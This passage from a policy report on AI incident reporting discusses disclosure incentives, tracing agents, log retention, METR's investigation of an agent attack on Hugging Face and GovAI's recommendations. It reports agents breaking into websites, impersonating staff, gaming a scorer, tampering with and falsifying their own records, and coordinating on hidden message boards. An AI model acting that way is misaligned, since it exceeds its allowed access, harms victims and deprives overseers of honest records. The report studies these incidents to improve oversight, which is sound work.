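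Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement contains no deadlines. Without a deadline or a definition of "serious", a signatory could wait as long as OpenAI did in Australia without clearly breaking its promise.

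Few countries have stable incident-reporting systems to connect to such schemes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compared 24 countries' arrangements as of 31 August and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found particularly large gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. The comparison relies on public information, so it would miss classified exchanges like the one between the NSA and the NCSC. The Conference is based in Beijing, but a Cambridge researcher helped lead the project, and the finding is consistent with how little sharing is documented elsewhere.

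### What would play the part of travel bans

Countries that report outbreaks risk travel bans. Similarly, if a country's developer or institute reports a dangerous capability, other countries could block that country's models, exclude them from government contracts or impose conditions on their sale.

At least one regulator has already restricted an AI service partly because of a fault its developer disclosed. In March 2023 OpenAI disclosed that a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users other people's chat titles and payment details. A week later Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The authority mentioned the breach but also objected to OpenAI's legal basis for collecting data and its lack of age checks. Governments have also restricted AI products without a developer disclosing a problem.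 Australia, for example, barred the Chinese model DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 on security grounds.

Under Laxminarayan and Malani's reasoning, a response like Italy's discourages disclosure, while restrictions based on suspicion make silence less attractive. Based on Ge's model, the losses would probably be uneven. A country whose businesses depend on American models would suffer if it blocked them, so American developers might face few restrictions. Developers from a less connected country could lose their foreign customers after one honest report, so they would have more reason to stay silent.

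A testing institute may feel the same pressure on behalf of its country's industry. Most of the unflattering results that Britain's institute publishes are about American models, so they cannot do much damage to British exports. If its American counterpart published similar results, it would be exposing companies whose sales the US government wants to promote.

Findings about dangerous capabilities are also harder to share than findings about disease, because no government wants an outbreak, but many would like a model that can break encryption or enter a defended network. A country that reports such a finding may lose customers in cautious countries and prompt ambitious ones to build the same capability.

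Governments could reduce the loss of customers by agreeing that, when a developer reports a danger, they will restrict the model only if the developer fails to deal with it within a set time. Importing countries would probably insist on an exception for urgent threats, and would want some way to confirm that the developer had dealt with the danger.

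## Discovery by outsiders and independent investigation

A safe harbour reduces what a developer loses by reporting, while outsiders who can find incidents themselves increase what it can expect to lose by staying silent, because they make discovery more likely. In the earlier invented example, an organisation that would lose 9 by reporting stayed silent as long as the chance of discovery was below 30%.

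Several weak routes to discovery can together lead an organisation to report an incident, even if none would do so alone. Suppose that victims, journalists, employees and auditors each have an independent 10% chance of exposing an incident. In this example, the organisation stays silent if only three of them could expose it, because the chance of exposure is 27% (1 − 0.9³), but reports if all four could, because the chance rises to 34%. In practice a fourth route usually adds less than this, because journalists often hear of incidents from victims and employees.

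In one recent case, discovery was almost certain. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, gave some agents an impossible task. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to break into it, and impersonated Epoch's staff. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, although no regulator required it, and Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this candour to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish, but concedes that both also had reputations to protect.

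### Victims, volunteers and journalists

A victim can notice an intrusion without realising that AI caused it. On 24 May 2026 agents began posting on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. In Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June apart from a brief return in July. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut them down, which would mean that somebody at OpenAI knew about them more than two months before the public did.

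Outside researchers found the activity in late August and reconstructed around 18,000 posts, according to TechSpot. Within hours of Reuters reporting it, volunteers were finding more sites. One volunteer had his AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases that the escaped agents used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a school chemistry class. Most finds consisted of a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed many of them. OpenAI had said that its escaped agents targeted sites besides Hugging Face, but it had described only the Hugging Face attack in detail, as Fortune (2026) noted.

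Volunteers can find only what agents leave on public pages. They could not have seen the access to Australia's Medicare system or the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Journalists can find more because they have sources inside companies and governments, but only if someone talks to them or they obtain a document.

### Tracing an agent to its developer

The volunteers could read what the agents had posted, but on most of the new sites they could not tell which company was running the agents. A website normally records each visitor's network address, which identifies a computer but not the model, its developer or the person who gave it a task.

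Developers can make tracing easier by having their agents sign each request with a cryptographic key, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does when it browses the web. This works for agents that stay within their limits, but an agent that has escaped may send unsigned requests or use someone else's computer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access to a machine that an unrelated customer had rented from a cloud company, so an investigator could have traced the attack to the wrong party.

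It can be easier to identify who is responsible for an intrusion by starting from the developer's records. The victim describes the intrusion, and the developer checks whether its logs match. OpenAI and Hugging Face settled who was responsible this way on 20 July, but only after OpenAI had found suspicious activity on its own systems. A victim who didn't know whose agent was involved would have to ask every developer. A government office could forward the question to all of them and require an answer within a few days.

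### Logs, audits and employees

Tracing fails if the developer has deleted its logs or never kept any. James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged" in the summary of a talk for NIST (2026). OpenAI found the Australian access up to 54 days after it happened. If the company had deleted its records after 30 days, it might never have discovered the access.

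Investigators also need records of what people did. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical records, such as an agent's actions and permissions, from organisational ones, such as who approved a change and how staff passed on a warning. Only organisational records could show why OpenAI's on-call team let the hacking test continue after an alert.

Storing logs costs much less than analysing them. A billion agent runs averaging 100,000 tokens each (the word fragments that models process) would take up 400 terabytes at four bytes a token, and cloud storage would cost roughly $10,000 a month. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse some 1,300 transcripts and their accompanying messages. Customers' privacy is a stronger reason than cost not to keep logs for long, but it hardly applies to a developer's internal tests.

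An audit can establish whether a developer keeps usable logs and acts on its alerts, but it is a poor way to find rare incidents. If one run in a million contains an intrusion, an auditor who reads 10,000 runs at random has a 1% chance of seeing one. An auditor would find more by reading every serious alert from the past year and the staff's response to it. Such a review would have turned up OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to give outside evaluators about as much access as their own staff have. OpenAI also supports the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent verification.

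Employees can reveal incidents that left no trace outside the company and explain what managers knew. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI its training approach could lead to such an event. A regulator who had heard that warning in time could have asked how OpenAI was containing its tests.

California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not protect an engineer who reported something like the Medicare access, which fell below the law's threshold.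 In Europe, the AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. Even with anonymous reporting, an employee in a small team may be easy to identify, and employees can't report an incident that nobody in the company has noticed.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On 29 July METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the attack. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

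The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used an improvised message board. To check for gaps, they took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not test the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

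METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks have this fault.

METR found that the agents could already produce the answers, although people had generally described the attack as an attempt to steal them. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. They expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

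The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. At least 20% showed interest in tampering with their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which were all small experiments as far as the investigators could tell.

The three investigators could not read so many records themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and described the attackers' conduct too charitably. The investigators caught some of these mistakes and expect they missed others.

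OpenAI had agreed in advance that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it used its right to remove other information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed details of how it had trained the internal model. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected its editing decisions.

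Similar terms can leave readers with much less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not an incident investigation, lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR could publish its overall conclusions and list what was missing, but readers cannot check how it reached those conclusions.

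Much about the Hugging Face attack remains unanswered. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR did not examine:

- how the behaviour arose during training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- the message boards that agents had used since May
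- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs worked

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI at the time. Forlini noted that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

### What GovAI would require

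GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published a brief by Zaheed Kara on 18 September 2026 that addresses many of these gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
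4. require more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions
5. specify which data frontier developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and ensure that the rest of the industry hears the lessons

Kara argues that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. EU rules do not require an outside investigation, and California's duty to report did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. An investigator with legal authority could choose which records to read and examine the company's decisions as well as its agents' conduct, whereas METR needed OpenAI's agreement for both.

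Such an investigator would depend on attribution and preserved data. If nobody can connect an agent to a company, there is no one to investigate. This is the case for most of the websites that volunteers found. Incomplete data also slows investigations. OpenAI's transcripts did not record when each action took place, so METR had to estimate the times before it could reconstruct the attack. Because agents may try to alter their own records, developers need to keep copies where the agents cannot reach them.

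### Cost, secrecy and capacity

Investigations are expensive. If lawmakers had required one whenever an agent broke into another organisation's systems, the incidents disclosed in 2026 might have led to about ten investigations. At $400,000 each, the computing alone would have cost $4 million. That is a large share of the $10 million a year that CAISSI, the US testing centre, receives, but a small sum for the largest developers, who could pay through a levy.

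Developers also object that investigators would see trade secrets and details useful to attackers. These concerns justify keeping some findings out of a public report, but the company under investigation should not decide which. An official could decide after hearing the company's objections, and publish a list of what the report omits. Even then, more people would know the secrets, and some investigators might later work for a rival.

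The shortage of investigators is harder to solve, because few people can interpret agents' transcripts and many of them work for developers. AI analysts can read faster, but *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) have an incentive to mislead investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise this problem. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied. Investigators could repeat the analysis with a second developer's model and check by hand the points where the two models disagree.

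### From reports to prevention

Analysts start by working out what caused a single event. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides causes into three types: those in the system, those in its circumstances and those in the agent's reasoning. The Hugging Face attack involved all three. OpenAI had trained the models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, which one of its researchers thought might explain their behaviour. The circumstances included impossible test tasks, and the agents reasoned from a mistaken belief about the scorer. Each cause suggests a different fix, and removing impossible tasks is probably the easiest.

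Other causes become visible only when someone compares many events, which the FAA failed to do with reports about helicopters near Washington. For AI, the main collections are public databases, which reveal little that is new because they depend mostly on the news. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years companies and governments have not contributed as he had hoped, partly because a company's written record of harm can become evidence against it. He suggests that governments begin by collecting AI security incidents, since they already coordinate information about software flaws and companies object less to this kind of collection.

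The databases also contain errors. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries covering the DseWiki episode, all with AI-generated summaries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the episode to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the episode with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone counting entries would get both the number of incidents and the trend wrong.

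Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to draw better conclusions from such data by borrowing methods from disease surveillance. They correct for the delay before an incident is reported, divide the number of incidents by a measure of how much people use the technology, and allow for surges in media attention. The aim is to place each type of incident in one of six phases:

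- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion, unmitigated
- endemic (persistently common), unmitigated
- endemic, mitigated
- rare, mitigated

Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use can reverse a trend. Suppose self-driving cars have 10 incidents in a year when they drive one million miles, and 20 in a year when they drive four million. The rate falls from 10 to 5 incidents per million miles, even though the number of incidents doubles.

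The researchers' database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. They analysed 75 of these, which involved self-driving cars and occurred between July 2014 and February 2025. The average delay before a report was 170 days, and 57% of months had no incidents. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision and the miles driven, so the researchers could compare the news-based data with a much more complete record. They concluded that statistical models alone could not establish the risk, but that experts who combined the models with their own knowledge could reasonably judge the phase. Incidents with self-driving cars rose and fell repeatedly, while fraud using deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) showed a lasting shift.

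For AI agents, the equivalent of miles driven would be the number of runs or hours of activity, which only the companies running the agents know. A law that requires developers to report incidents should therefore require these figures too, so that regulators can tell whether a rise in incidents is due to agents becoming more dangerous or just more common.

A warning about one incident can help developers find others. According to Matias and Zhang, after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Developers need to know what happened and what signs it left to search their own records this way, so an announcement that an incident occurred is not enough.

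Someone then has to check that the repairs were made, which is difficult if the causes are secret. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare incident, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government did not release the review's findings. Services Australia, whose website the agent had entered, helped run the review. Outsiders can check whether the government carries out each recommendation, but without the findings they cannot check whether the recommendations address what went wrong. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommendations, and tracks whether recipients act on the recommendations.

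### Agents that frontier developers cannot see

Most of these measures assume that a developer can observe its models. But when a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer has no logs of what it does. Matias and Zhang criticise New York's RAISE Act for concentrating on models that took a lot of computation to train. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to another) that could adapt its strategy as it spread.

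They would have regulators judge risk by an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting where it works. They would also extend reporting along the supply chain, possibly to the businesses that run agents. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, which publishes examples of agents' activity on the internet, offers some support for this. In October a volunteer described models from MiniMax, xAI and the GLM series trying to get around websites' restrictions during test runs, but did not establish that any had succeeded. Another post described a possible new agent task whose model and operator were unknown.

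A reporting duty on everyone who runs an agent would cover a vast number of businesses, many without staff who could recognise an incident, and criminals would not report their own attacks. Evidence of those attacks would have to come from victims and the cloud companies whose computers the agents use. Frontier developers are still the sensible place to start, because there are few of them, they hold central logs and they usually encounter new abilities first. Regulators could then add businesses that let agents handle money, other people's accounts or critical systems, whichever model they use.
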